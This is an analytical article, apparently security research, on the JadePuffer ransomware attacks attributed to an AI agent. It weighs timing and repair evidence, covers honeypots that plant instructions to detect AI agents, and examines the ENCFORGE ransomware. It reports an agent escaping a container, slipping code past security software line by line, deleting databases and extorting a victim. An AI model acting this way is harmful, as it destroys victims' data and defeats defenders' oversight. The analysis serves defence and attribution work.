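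In the May attack, Clark found a more revealing comment above a block of commands that searched for credentials. It was in Chinese and meant "See what else we can do," which makes sense only if its author was still deciding what to do next. None of JadePuffer's published comments is like this.

The May report also lists habits that make more sense if a program, not a person, is reading the output, such as cutting long results short. An agent has a reason to do this because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. JadePuffer's code does it at least once, although Clark doesn't point it out. The payload that fetched the credentials file from MinIO saved the whole file but printed only the first 3,000 characters, which a tidy programmer might also have done.

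Before starting encryption, JadePuffer wrote a small file to record that its cleanup was finished. Clark also takes this as a sign of an agent, but it is weak evidence because ordinary scripts often write such files so that a later step can check that an earlier one has finished.

### The 31-second repair

Clark considers the agent's response to failure the most precise evidence that it was working by itself. The main example is the administrator account it added to Nacos.

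| Time (UTC) | Event | Seconds since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | A payload adds the account | |
| 19:34:36 | Login with the new account fails | 12 |
| 19:34:48 | A payload tries Nacos's default login and calculates a hash for a simpler password | 12 |
| 19:35:07 | A payload deletes the account and adds it again, calculating the hash in a different way | 19 |
| 19:35:18 | Login succeeds | 11 |

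The 31 seconds run from the failed login to the corrected payload. The original payload had started a second Python process to hash the password with bcrypt, a standard password-hashing library. According to Clark, this second process could not find bcrypt. It would then have returned nothing, and because the payload did not check for errors, it would have stored an empty hash, which no password matches. The corrected payload loaded bcrypt directly, printed its version number to confirm it was there, and rebuilt the account.

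This is plausible, since a server can have several Python installations and a library may be present in only one of them. But Clark presents the explanation as a possibility, and the repair changed the password as well as the method. The old password contained a symbol that cuts a web address short unless the sender encodes it. If the login request carried the password in the address, the simpler password alone might have solved the problem, so the successful login doesn't confirm the diagnosis.

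A fixed script is a poor explanation for this sequence. Scripts often contain a fallback, but a programmer who foresaw that the original method would store an empty hash would have replaced the method instead of writing a second program to clean up after it.

The sequence does less to rule out a person using an AI assistant. Clark argues that a human would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write a new script, and Crystal Morin added on the Microsoft podcast that nobody could even type 15 lines of code in that time. Both compare the agent with a person working by hand, but a person with an assistant would not have to type the code or even understand the error.

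If a person was approving each step, they had only the 11 to 19 seconds between events to look at the last result and agree to go on, and the model had to write the next payload in the same time. Someone watching the screen could have managed that, but would hardly have had time to work out what had gone wrong. So a person may have approved the repair, but the model almost certainly diagnosed the problem.

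### Three other corrections

Clark gives three more examples, without times. In one, the agent asked the MinIO file store for a listing in the JSON data format but received it in XML, another format, and the next payload could read XML. The mistake is more informative than the correction, because code written during the attack is more likely to contain a wrong guess like this than a script tested beforehand. MinIO's storage protocol returns such listings in XML, so anyone who had tested a script would have found the error on the first run.

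The abandoned attempt to forge a Nacos token fits all three explanations. When the server rejected the forgery, the agent tried another method, which a script can do with a single line of code.

The blocked database deletion is harder to judge. MySQL had blocked the deletion of a database because another one referred to it, and the next payload switched off the check that had blocked it. Clark argues that this required understanding why the deletion had failed. But MySQL's error message normally identifies the problem, and switching off the check is standard advice on programming forums. Clark also writes that the deletion failed "silently", which leaves it unclear what the agent was responding to. The correction may not have worked. On the podcast, Clark recalled the agent trying several ways around the restriction, but the written report shows only one.

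A script's author could have prepared for any one of these problems, but preparing for all of them, on a server with this combination of programs, would have taken a lot of work. Despite that work, the author would have left in the faulty hash and the wrong data format.

### Text planted on the server

The third line of evidence is the agent's reaction to text that it found on the target. According to Clark, the agent did something that made sense only if it had read and understood the text, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. Clark withholds the text, its location and what the agent did from the written reports on JadePuffer, presumably because attackers could use these details to avoid the trap.

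In August, Clark explained the method in general terms on the podcast. Sysdig had planted encoded paragraphs in the system, which it may also write in rare languages. Each paragraph describes where to find a resource without spelling out the address, so an ordinary program that searches text for web addresses won't find it. The reader has to decode the paragraph, understand it and put the address together. If a request for that address then arrives, something has understood the text. Clark's account also makes it more likely that the Langflow server was a decoy, because Sysdig was able to hide these paragraphs on it.

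A similar trap had worked a month earlier, in an attack on 29 May described in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026). Sysdig had placed a canary, a harmless marker that exposes anyone who uses it, inside an error message. The attacker's software read the message and sent a request to the address that the marker referred to. Sysdig had also wrapped an instruction in control codes that make it invisible on a normal terminal screen. A person looking at the screen would not have seen the instruction, but the attacker's software repeated it back.

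Such traps rule out a fixed script, unless it passes what it finds to a language model, which would make it close to an agent. A person using an AI assistant could also trigger them, because the assistant would read the planted paragraph and suggest visiting the hidden address, and the person would only have to agree. The time between the attacker receiving the text and requesting the address would help distinguish an agent from a person with an assistant, but Sysdig has not published it.

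### How honeypots detect AI agents

The Palisade Research honeypot combined planted text with timing because Reworr and Volkov assumed that a person cannot follow a written instruction as quickly as a model. They put instructions in the message that visitors see at login, in the output of common commands and in files. In tests on agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o, a note disguised as an important message from the agent's owner worked better than a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions. A visitor that obeyed then received a further request to reveal its original instructions.

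The test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Most ordinary bots did too, so a fast reply could only help rule out humans. Reworr and Volkov labelled a visitor a confirmed AI agent only if it both obeyed the text and replied quickly. They thought one attacker, who obeyed but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, was probably a human following the instructions.

The time limit from the Palisade tests can't be carried over to JadePuffer, even though gaps of 11 to 19 seconds would look human by that standard. It was set in 2024 for agents that returned one-line commands. JadePuffer sent a complete program each time, and 15 lines of code take longer to write. Many newer models add further delay by writing out long reasoning before they answer. Reworr and Volkov also warn that their system looks for autonomous agents and does not cover attackers who use AI as a tool, which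 is the case that matters most here.

Planted instructions have since become less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that these instructions generally work poorly on leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and can alert the agent to the trap. The paper's decoys instead require the agent to supply information in return for something it wants. One imitates a service that issues access keys only to clients that name their model and write a short record of the planned change, which the agent can do without abandoning its task.

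Sysdig's hidden addresses have a similar advantage, because a model that ignores instructions from strangers may still try an address it finds.

### The Bitcoin address and the number of payloads

Clark lists the Bitcoin address as the fourth line of evidence but calls it an unresolved question. It adds very little to the case for an agent. The address points to a model only if the model reproduced it from training data and the operator did not supply it. Even then, it would show only that a model wrote the ransom note, perhaps before the attack. A person who needed a placeholder could also have copied the address from Bitcoin's documentation.

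The payment address in the ransom note may indicate how closely anybody was watching the agent. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the address belongs to somebody else and compares the operator to an amateur. If Walton is right, anyone who was checking every payload and wanted to be paid missed the wrong address, and had a second chance to notice it when the agent rewrote the note two minutes later. This is weak evidence against careful supervision, but not against somebody approving each step without reading it. A careful supervisor would also have seen the encryption key on the screen and could have kept it.

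Besides the four lines of evidence, Clark cites the volume of activity, with more than 600 distinct payloads in what the report calls "a compressed window". On the podcast, Clark put the number at 600 to 800 and called it indirect evidence. A simple scanner can send thousands of requests an hour, so the argument depends on the payloads being different from one another and suited to the target. Clark does not say how different two payloads had to be to count as distinct, or how long the window was.

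The number of payloads can also overstate how many decisions the attacker made. Clark reports that during the July attack, JadePuffer sent one script to the server a line at a time, with a separate request for each line. Even so, a person working by hand would be very unlikely to write hundreds of programs for one target in a short time. A person using an AI assistant could produce that many much more easily.

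### Could a person have approved every step?

Truesec, a Swedish security company, raises this objection in *AI Used in Ransomware Attack*. It accepts the comments as a clear sign that the attacker used AI, but says there is too little information to tell whether an agent acted alone or a human evaluated each step and then gave the AI new instructions.

The published timings do not exclude this. If the model needed five seconds to write each payload in the Nacos sequence, the person would have had between 6 and 14 seconds to read the result and respond. That is enough time to type "login failed, fix it" or press a key.

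A person is less likely to have approved each step if the pace continued. The average gap in the sequence was 13.5 seconds, and at that rate 600 payloads would take two and a quarter hours. Someone could press an approval key that often for that long, but could not think much about each step. Many agent programs also let the user turn off approval requests, and an operator facing hundreds of them would have had good reason to do so.

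But only Sysdig knows whether the pace continued. It published exact times for 54 seconds of the June attack, chosen because they were its clearest example of speed. Evidence of a person at work would be in the slower parts of the attack, if there were any.

Morin says that a human who makes decisions during an attack leaves noticeable breaks in the timeline, and that changes in that person's prompts show up as changes in the scripts, whereas an agent "doesn't pause". The Nacos sequence passes this test, but five timestamps are too few for the result to mean much.

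Clark gives a longer series of times for the July attack, covering seven versions of the scripts that JadePuffer wrote to break out of a container. The gaps between versions range from 22 seconds to 2 minutes and 24 seconds. In the longest gap, a person could have read the previous output and typed a paragraph of advice. But the previous script may still have been running, since it was meant to copy a program and run a trial scan for files to encrypt. A model can also take a minute or more over a difficult problem. A long pause therefore doesn't prove that a person was involved, although hundreds of steps without a long pause would be strong evidence that no one was.

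The other half of Morin's test is harder to apply. When a script changes between versions, evidence from the server may not show whether a person gave a new instruction or the model made a correction.

The repairs and the reaction to planted text make a fixed script very unlikely. A model wrote the code and diagnosed at least some of the failures. It is still unclear whether a person was approving the steps, but an agent running alone for long stretches would explain the pace and the unnoticed mistakes better than a supervised one. An operator could also have supervised only part of the attack, either watching the break-in and then leaving, or coming back before the deletions. Clark told CyberScoop that the model's own decision-making drove the attack "end-to-end", but 54 seconds of timings are not enough to establish that.

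### Which model the attacker used

Nobody has publicly identified the model. It can't be inferred from the AI keys that the agent looked for on the Langflow server, because the agent must already have been running on a model when it started looking.

Morin thinks the model may have had no safety restrictions, or may have run on stolen computing power. Sysdig had recently seen both in another case, where an attacker used someone else's exposed server to run a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with its safeguards removed. Morin cites no evidence of either from the JadePuffer attack.

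Asking an agent for its name does not reliably identify the model. When Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that asked, the agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. The researchers did better by listing common false names and accepting the first plausible name not on the list, which identified the right model in 89% of runs.

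When an agent gave no usable name, the researchers compared its writing with samples from known models. Their program counts sequences of two to five characters and finds the model whose samples have the most similar pattern. Together, the two methods identified the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. Comparing the writing still helped when the researchers told the agents to lie about their names.

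The researchers could also identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its commands. One decoy leaves a request unanswered and measures how long the attacker's software waits before giving up, which varies between harnesses. With several such checks, they identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

JadePuffer's comments and ransom note might show a model's style. But comparison was easier with the decoys because they made every model write the same sort of document. For JadePuffer, Sysdig would need samples of attack code from each candidate model, preferably written for a similar task, and could still get a wrong answer if the real model was not among them. Neither of Clark's JadePuffer reports includes such a comparison.

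### Data that would settle the question

Sysdig has the arrival time of every payload it captured, which is some of the most useful data missing from its report. A full list would show whether the pace of the Nacos sequence lasted for minutes or hours.

The times and lengths of the payloads would also allow a more precise test than looking for pauses. A model takes longer to write a long program than a short one. If an agent was working alone, the gap between payloads should depend mostly on the length of the next payload and how long the last one took to run. A person would add unrelated delays, such as a phone call or a meal. Sysdig could publish the times and lengths without revealing the text it had planted.

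The agent's configuration would be more conclusive, because it would show the model, the operator's instructions and whether the agent had to ask for approval. Attackers sometimes expose such files by mistake. Pasquini and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found an attacker's session logs and configuration files and used them to identify the model as DeepSeek and the harness as Hermes Agent.

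If the operator used a commercial service, the company that ran the model may have a record of the session, including anything a person typed between steps. The company could search its records for the email address in the ransom note, which Sysdig has published. There would be no such record if the model ran on the operator's own computer or on a hijacked server.

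## What did a human still do?

A human helped start the attack, whether or not anyone approved the agent's steps. Clark told CyberScoop that the human "set up and pointed the operation", chose the victim and provided two servers. One was a command-and-control server, which compromised machines contact for instructions or files. The other was a staging server for stolen data.

In the same interview, Clark said that the model's own decisions had driven the attack from end to end, "rather than a human at the keyboard". Both statements can be true because they cover different parts of the crime. According to CyberScoop, the agent did everything from exploring the first server to delivering the ransom note. The human's known work came before that.

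Clark hardly mentions this preparation in the report of 1 July, which calls the campaign "fully automated". Clark also credits the model with "target prioritization", but the examples are databases on a server that the attacker had already selected. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the model picked the company. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the case as an attack with "no human directing it".

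### Evidence for the human's part

CyberScoop does not report how Sysdig knew what the human had done. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so it had to infer both the human's part and the agent's.

It is safe to infer that a human set up the servers, because the agent had to run somewhere and the Langflow machine could only contact a server that already existed. An agent with a stolen cloud account could in principle rent its own server, but there is no evidence that this one did.

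It is slightly less certain that a human chose the victim. The agent connected to one particular machine with a working root password that Sysdig never saw it steal. Most likely, somebody gave it both the address and the password. But the operator might have set only a broader goal, such as finding exposed databases and extorting their owners, and an earlier session of the agent might have found this one. Clark's word "pointed" suggests a more specific instruction.

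The password probably came from an earlier break-in, as CyberScoop infers. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* goes further and lists finding "the initial credentials to break in" among the human's tasks. Those credentials must be the database's, because the Langflow flaw required no login. ITPro's claim is firmer than Sysdig's written report, which gives the password's origin as unknown. The operator could have bought the password, guessed it or found it in a public leak, or an AI agent could have stolen it in a previous attack. So a human probably supplied the password, but it is much less certain that a human stole it.

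### Who did what

The table covers the whole crime, including the parts Sysdig could not record. "Agent" means a model wrote the code for that step, though a person may still have approved it.

| Part of the crime | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Human | Clark's statement to CyberScoop; the agent had a working password for that server |
| Providing the attacker's servers | Human | Clark's statement to CyberScoop |
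| Obtaining the root password | Unknown | Sysdig did not see where it came from; an earlier break-in is likely |
| Finding the Langflow server | Unknown | No published evidence |
| Entering the Langflow server | Agent, probably | The agent sent all its payloads through the flaw, but a scanner or a person could have tested it first |
| Exploring the server and searching for secrets | Agent | Captured code, including a correction after the file store returned an unexpected format |
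| Moving to the database server | Agent | Captured code shows the login; a human probably supplied the address and password |
| Taking over Nacos | Agent | Captured code and the 31-second repair |
| Encrypting the settings | Agent | Captured code; the operator's instructions are unknown |
| Deleting databases | Agent | Captured code; it is unknown whether the operator ordered this |
| Writing the ransom note | Agent | Captured code; the email address probably came from the operator, and the source of the Bitcoin address is unknown |
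| Collecting payment | Unknown | No known payment or negotiation |

The operator's instructions would be most useful for explaining the deletion, because the captured code fits two explanations. The operator may have told the agent that a copy already existed and ordered it to delete the originals. Or the agent may have made up the copy's existence and then, on its own initiative, destroyed the data its operator was trying to sell.

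Nobody has reported whether a person, an agent or no one read the inbox for the email address in the note. Crystal Morin said on the podcast with Clark that ransomware usually takes technical skill and the "business savvy" to persuade a victim to pay, and that in this case an LLM was all the attacker needed. The attack supports her claim only for the technical work. The published note did not name a price, the attacker may have had no key to sell, and no victim is known to have paid. The attack therefore does not show that an agent can negotiate with a victim or get the money out safely.

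### Three meanings of "autonomous"

Calling the attack autonomous could mean that nobody typed the commands, that nobody approved the steps or that nobody chose the goal. These claims need different evidence, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the others.

There is good evidence that nobody typed the commands. The agent's repairs to its code and its response to planted text indicate that a model wrote the code during the attack. Ordinary computer worms also spread without anybody typing. This attack was unusual because the commands did not exist beforehand and depended on what the agent found.

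It is still unclear whether anyone approved the steps, although the agent probably ran unattended for long stretches. This affects whether Sysdig's label fits, because Morin's definition of an agentic threat actor excludes an attacker who makes a decision between steps. On the podcast, Clark used a looser test, in which the attacker qualifies if an LLM handles "the back and forth" and it doesn't really matter how the person starts it off. Someone who pressed a key to approve each payload might meet Clark's test but not Morin's.

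The evidence suggests that a person chose the goal. "I think there's always a human behind it," Clark said on the podcast. The password and the attacker's servers also point to this. In the second report, Clark writes that the first attack showed a human can point an agent at an environment and leave the extortion to a model.

Within that goal, the agent seems to have had a lot of freedom. It decided which storage folders to open first, gave up on forging a login token and spent eight minutes looking for a way out of the database. If the comment about "high-ROI" databases reflects its own judgement, it also ranked the victim's data by value. Some of these choices about how to carry out the extortion had serious consequences for the victim, but none required the agent to want money or to decide that extortion was worth doing.

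In other attacks, humans and AI agents divide the work differently. *3AM Hits European Schools*, a November 2026 Bitdefender investigation by Baciu, describes a ransomware attack in which a human operator and an AI agent each did part of the work.

### Was the operator an amateur?

Aaron Walton, the threat intelligence analyst whom Scholes quotes on Expel's blog, worries that people retelling Sysdig's findings discuss the model and forget the person directing it. Walton points out that Sysdig named the operator JadePuffer, while other people use the name for the agent and its actions. Walton thinks this blames AI instead of the person using it, and makes people afraid of attacks that choose their own targets.

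Sysdig's definition of an agentic threat actor partly supports Walton on the name, because it treats the agent as the operator's tool. But the confusion was already in Clark's first report, whose conclusion describes "an autonomous agent" choosing among its targets and destroying a database, without mentioning the person who sent it there. The Hacker News (2026) likewise wrote that a model had "handled the whole job", although it described only the steps from the break-in to the destruction of the database.

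Walton thinks the operator was unskilled because they let the agent encrypt a system without making sure that it stored the key, and because they did not provide their Bitcoin address. Scholes shortens the second point to "no bitcoin address for extortion", which is wrong because the ransom note did contain one. Walton may have meant that the address was not the operator's own, which is likely but unproven.

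The missing key is the better argument. Anyone who planned to return the data for money should have checked that they could, and a trial run on a test database would have revealed the problem. An operator with a full record of the session might still have had the key, but relying on that would also have been careless.

Both mistakes concern getting paid, though, so they are weaker evidence of the operator's ability to break into computers. Somebody obtained a working root password for a company's production database, and somebody set up an agent that could use it. Neither necessarily takes much skill, since the password could have been bought and the agent could have been an existing program. But the mistakes don't show that the operator was incapable of the technical work, because the agent did most of it. A skilled intruder who delegated a break-in and didn't check the result closely could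 have left the same evidence as a beginner.

Walton and Clark disagree less than they seem to. Clark told CyberScoop that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". If Walton is right about the operator, JadePuffer is an example of what worries Clark, because a person who could not run a ransomware business still destroyed a company's data. Walton's point about responsibility holds even if nobody approved any of the individual steps. Someone who gives an agent the password to another company's database and sends it to extort money has chosen to commit the crime, even if the agent does more damage than they expected.

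### Who was behind it?

Nobody has publicly identified the operator, and it is unclear whether JadePuffer is one person or a group. Sysdig found no link to a known ransomware group or state. CyberScoop describes the attacker as financially motivated, as the ransom note suggests. Clark told CyberScoop that Sysdig had not yet seen JadePuffer attack other victims.

The lack of a link to known extortionists is only weak evidence that the operator is new. Clark compared JadePuffer's contact address, a letter followed by eight digits, with those of known database extortionists, which tend to be descriptive names that appear in thousands of attacks. The name of the ransom table was also unfamiliar. But an experienced criminal can open a new email account in minutes, and a model asked to write a ransom note may generate a new table name.

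AI agents also remove some of the clues that investigators often use to recognise a group, such as its tools, habits and coding style. When a model writes the code, the style may come from the model, which thousands of other people can use. Morin made this argument on the podcast with Clark, and added that an operator who gave an agent a custom program would leave a more distinctive trace.

The noisiness of the JadePuffer attack is weak evidence of who was behind it. Clark suggested on the podcast that states generally try to stay hidden while ordinary criminals care less, which would suggest crime rather than espionage, but acknowledged that others might disagree. Clark also said that asking a model to be stealthy makes it more likely to refuse, so an operator who wanted a quiet attack might have had to accept a noisy one.

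Sysdig has a stronger basis for attributing the June and July attacks to the same operator. In the second report, Clark calls the matching email address the strongest link. Anyone could have copied the address after Sysdig published it on 1 July, so it is not conclusive alone, but an imitator would have had little to gain because the victim's reply would have gone to somebody else. The July attack also came from the same network address as the June one. This is harder to fake, because a copycat who wanted to read the server's responses would have had to control JadePuffer's machine or at least send traffic through it.

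Morin asked on the podcast whether attribution matters much if the defender stops the attack. It may not matter to a company trying to protect its database, but it matters a great deal for Walton's argument, because courts can hold an operator accountable only if somebody finds them.

The infrastructure the human provided is probably the best place to look for their identity. According to Clark, the supposed staging server was at the hosting company InterServer. The machine that sent the attacks was on a network in the Netherlands, and by July Clark had traced another of JadePuffer's servers to Google's cloud. These locations don't show where the operator lives, since anyone can rent a server abroad. But a hosting company may have a customer's payment details and the IP addresses they logged in from. If the operator used a false name or somebody else's account, investigators would then have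 to trace who was behind it.

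## What changed when the attacker returned in July?

JadePuffer probably returned on 3 July, two days after Sysdig's first report, and entered the same Langflow server through the same flaw. In June the agent had used that server to attack somebody else's database. In July it tried to encrypt files on the server's host machine with a finished ransomware program called ENCFORGE. Clark presents this as a large step forward. ENCFORGE was better designed than the June scripts, but the published evidence doesn't show that it encrypted anything.

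### Signs of the same operator

The July attack used the same contact address and network address as the June attack. The contact address is in the ransom note built into ENCFORGE, so it links the program to the operator, and the network address links the break-in to the same operator. "They made it easy on us," Clark said on the Microsoft podcast about the repeated network address.

The session began much like the first one. The agent checked which account it was using and what kind of machine it was on, then searched for cloud keys, database logins and other credentials. It used what it found to try to access internal databases and caches (stores of temporary data). Clark doesn't say whether any of the credentials worked.

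### The failed download

Langflow was running in a container, so ransomware started there could normally have encrypted only the container's own files. But the agent found the Docker socket, which offered a way to control the host, the machine running the container. It had also looked for the socket in June.

The agent first tried to download ENCFORGE from the attacker's server, but found that no file had arrived. The download probably failed because the agent left out the dot at the start of the file's name. When Sysdig's researchers tried the name without the dot, the server replied that there was no such file. They found the right name in the server's index page, where the agent could have found it too.

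There may have been a second fault. The download tool the agent used normally saves whatever a server returns, even an error page, so a wrong name alone should still have left a file. A missing folder or a blocked connection would explain why there was no file.

After the download failed, the agent built a way out of the container, which Clark treats as a sign of an AI adapting to failure. The agent did change its approach, but the escape did not fix the download. It would have had to escape even if the file had arrived, because the files it was trying to encrypt were outside the container.

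### Breaking out of the container

The agent wrote a series of Python scripts and sent each one through the Langflow flaw. Clark gives the total time as 5 minutes and 24 seconds, but the timestamps in the same report run from 12:07:01 to 12:12:28, which is 5 minutes and 27 seconds. Clark also counts six scripts, while the timeline lists seven versions under five file names.

The first version could only send requests to Docker. The second added a way to copy a file out of the container, and the third put the repeated steps into a shared function. The fourth created a new container for each command and removed it afterwards. The fifth connected to Docker directly from Python instead of relying on a separate program. The sixth copied ENCFORGE to the host and started it in a trial mode that only looks for files, and the seventh added the real encryption run.

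The agent sent the first script one line at a time, which, as Clark points out, made each request look harmless to security software that searches for known attack code. It sent every later script whole, in encoded form. The function it used wasn't meant to return any confirmation, so each script saved itself and then deliberately caused an error, with the size of the saved file in the error message that Langflow sent back.

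Clark says every version corrected a specific failure in the one before. The report lists the changes but not the errors that led to them, and some of the changes look more like tidying than repairs. One plausible repair is to the way the scripts copied a file out of a container, which required the number that the host had given to a program running inside it. An early version used a fixed number, 4242, and a later one got the current number from Docker. If the fixed number was wrong, the copy would have failed.

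### Did ENCFORGE encrypt anything?

The last script copied ENCFORGE from the container to the host, ran the trial, started the real encryption and, five seconds later, counted the files whose names ended in ".locked", the extension that ENCFORGE adds. Sysdig published the script but not the count or any other output.

The script's first step copies ENCFORGE from the container folder where the agent had just found no file, and Clark describes nothing that would have put the file there in the meantime. If it was still missing, the copy failed and there was nothing to run. Sysdig got its copy of ENCFORGE from the attacker's server, not from the compromised machine. This fits a failed delivery, but it is weak evidence because ENCFORGE deletes itself after running.

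However, the sixth script had already attempted the copy and the trial run. If the agent had seen an error saying the file did not exist, it would more likely have fixed the copy than gone on to the real run. It had 2 minutes and 24 seconds before the next version, enough time for a second download, though Clark's report doesn't mention one. Clark also describes the final escape as working, but said on the podcast only that the attacker "tried to run ransomware on the host".

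The server was probably a decoy, so its Docker service may have been fake too. If so, the service could have returned convincing replies even though there was no host to encrypt.

The Hacker News (2026) correctly says the evidence shows that the attacker tried to encrypt files, but not how many were affected, if any. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* goes further, reporting that ENCFORGE "swept every model variant on shared storage in one pass". In Clark's report, this describes what the program could do in a typical company, not what it did here. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (2026) describes encrypted model files and significant financial harm. But Clark explained in August that the machine had no AI models on it or within reach. The attacker was apparently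 hoping to find some.

### What ENCFORGE looks for

ENCFORGE is written in the programming language Go and needs no other software on the target to run. It searches the disk for about 180 file types, which it recognises by their extensions. On the podcast, Clark remembered about 130 types, 20 to 30 of them specific to AI.

Some of these files contain model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without. Others are vector indexes, which represent documents as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. ENCFORGE also looks for files in common training data formats.

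Clark writes that ENCFORGE is "not a general-purpose file encryptor adapted for AI environments" but was designed for them. The list of file types it targets only partly supports this. Clark names 22 types related to AI, about an eighth of the total, and ordinary data analysts use several of them, such as Parquet and DuckDB. ENCFORGE also looks for Apple's word-processing, spreadsheet and password files, and the programs it is set to shut down on Windows include Outlook, Word and OneNote. This would also fit a general ransomware program whose author had added AI files to the usual targets.

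The help text is better evidence of an interest in AI. Its two examples of extra file types an operator can add are an old format for model weights and LoRA, a small set of adjustments that adapts an existing model to a particular task. An author thinking only of office computers would be unlikely to choose these examples.

### How the encryption works

ENCFORGE uses hybrid encryption, combining AES with RSA. AES is fast enough for large files, but the same key encrypts and decrypts them, so the attacker has to keep that key from the victim. RSA uses a pair of keys, and only the private key can decrypt what the public key has encrypted. RSA is slow, and a key of the size used here can encrypt fewer than 256 bytes at a time, which is enough for a 32-byte AES key but too little for most files.

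The operator makes the RSA key pair before the attack, keeps the private key and builds the public key into ENCFORGE. On the victim's machine, ENCFORGE makes a new AES key, encrypts the files with it and then encrypts the AES key with the public key. Once ENCFORGE has discarded the original AES key, the victim has only the encrypted copy. A victim who pays can send that copy to the operator, who decrypts it with the private key and returns the AES key.

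This means the operator no longer has to save a key during the attack, which solves the problem that probably made the June settings unrecoverable. Earlier ransomware such as Egregor used the same combination of AES and RSA, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Encrypted for Impact*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

| | June attack | July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | MySQL's built-in function | ENCFORGE |
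| Intended target | Nacos settings in one database | About 180 file types across the host's disk |
| Method | AES, probably with a 128-bit key | AES with a 256-bit key, which a 2,048-bit RSA key then locks |
| What happened to the key | The code printed it once and did not save it | By design, a locked copy stays with the victim |
| Who could restore the data | Nobody, unless a copy of the key survived | Anyone with the private key |
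| Ransom note | Email and Bitcoin addresses; no deadline | Email address; seven-day deadline |
| Other damage | The agent deleted databases | None reported |
| Encrypted data | Nacos settings, judging by the captured code | No confirmed files |

The July note promises payment instructions and a key within 48 hours of an email, and threatens to delete the victim's key permanently after seven days. The operator would have to delete the private key to do this, because the encrypted AES key is on the victim's machine. If the operator had used the same copy of ENCFORGE on several victims, deleting the private key would also make it impossible to sell the others their data.

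According to the note, each victim has a unique key, which Clark interprets as a way to keep one victim's payment from helping others. This works even if several victims share one RSA pair, because the operator can decrypt the AES key from a single attack and send only that key.

ENCFORGE encrypts only parts of each file. Other ransomware programs do this too, because it saves time, especially with model weights, which can fill many gigabytes. A victim might be able to salvage the untouched parts of a table of training data, but a model with pieces missing is much less likely to be useful.

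A victim might be able to recover files without paying if ENCFORGE reuses part of its encryption from one file to the next, but Sysdig has not published enough detail to show whether it does. ENCFORGE uses AES in counter mode, which turns a key and a starting value into a long stream of bits, S, and combines it with the file by XOR. If P is the original and C the encrypted version, then C = P ⊕ S. If two files were encrypted with the same stream, a victim with a clean copy of the first could calculate S = C₁ ⊕ P₁ and then recover the second as P₂ = C₂ ⊕ S. Companies that use AI can often get a clean copy of at least one file, such as a public model that they can download again. A properly written program prevents this kind of recovery by using a different starting value for every file. Clark's report doesn't mention the starting values, and is inconsistent about whether ENCFORGE makes one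 key per run or one per file.

### No way to send data out

Sysdig found no networking code in ENCFORGE, so the program can't send files to the attacker. Sysdig also saw no sign of data theft in the session and no website for publishing stolen files. ENCFORGE can encrypt files without a connection because it contains the public key.

The agent could still have stolen data by other means, since it could run any code on the Langflow server. But an operator who relied on ENCFORGE alone would have only the encrypted files to bargain with, so a victim with good backups could ignore the demand.

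### Would the files have been destroyed?

ENCFORGE seems designed to let its operator restore the files it encrypts, so the title of Clark's second report describes it poorly as "ransomware built to destroy AI models". ENCFORGE shuts down programs that are using a file before encrypting it. It can also restart after an interruption without encrypting finished files a second time. Clark says double encryption would corrupt them. An attacker who only wanted to destroy models could overwrite them and would not need RSA.

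RansomLook's *VECT 2.0 Ransomware* describes Windows ransomware with two design faults that damage files so badly that no key can restore them. Nobody has reported similar faults in ENCFORGE, but there are also no reports of successful decryption. ENCFORGE's error messages mention a companion tool for making keys, keyforge, but Sysdig doesn't report finding it or a decryption program.

A victim without a backup effectively loses the encrypted data if the operator has lost the private key, never answers, or sends a decryption program that fails. Victims have little reason to trust JadePuffer, which in June demanded money for databases that the agent was deleting, apparently without having copied them.

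ENCFORGE also contains commands that delete Windows's automatic backup copies and turn off its recovery tools. They can't work on the Linux system that JadePuffer attacked. Clark concludes that ENCFORGE's author compiles the same code for different operating systems, so a Windows version probably exists.

### The cost of rebuilding a model

Clark estimates that replacing a company's encrypted model would cost between $75,000 and $500,000. The estimate is for a production-ready model that the company has fine-tuned, or trained further on its own data. Clark says it reflects current prices for renting AI chips, several training runs and the engineers' time, and depends mainly on the model's size and the data's complexity.

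The report doesn't give the size of the model, the hours of computing, the hourly price or the number of engineers, so nobody outside Sysdig can check the calculation. The introduction says training one model can cost "upwards of $500,000", which makes that amount a minimum, but everywhere else the report gives it as the maximum. On the podcast, Clark called the estimate very safe for a medium-sized model and said a bigger company could lose much more.

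The estimate may be closer to the cost of developing a model for the first time. Clark writes that the hardware for a single training run is fairly cheap, but that costs build up over repeated experiments. A company that had lost only the finished model would already know which experiment worked, and could save money by repeating only that one. It would save much less if the attack had also encrypted its training code and records. If the training data was gone too, the company would have to collect it again.

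Clark points out that companies often keep several specialised versions of a model in shared storage, where one attack could encrypt all of them. Multiplying the cost per model by the number of models can overstate the total, though, because such versions often share a base model and some data, so engineers would not have to repeat all the work for each one.

A recent backup of the weights makes most of this irrelevant. Clark writes that encrypted models "cannot be restored", but elsewhere in the report discusses restoring them from backups and recommends keeping some. Clark argues that a backup may be weeks or months older than the latest work, which is a problem for a model still in training. But a finished model normally doesn't change until somebody trains it again, so an old copy is as good as the original. In this respect models are easier to back up than a customer database, which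 can change every minute. The main difficulty is their size, though LoRA files are usually small.

Vector indexes need even less protection, because a company that still has the original documents can rebuild them with some computing time.

### Who wrote ENCFORGE?

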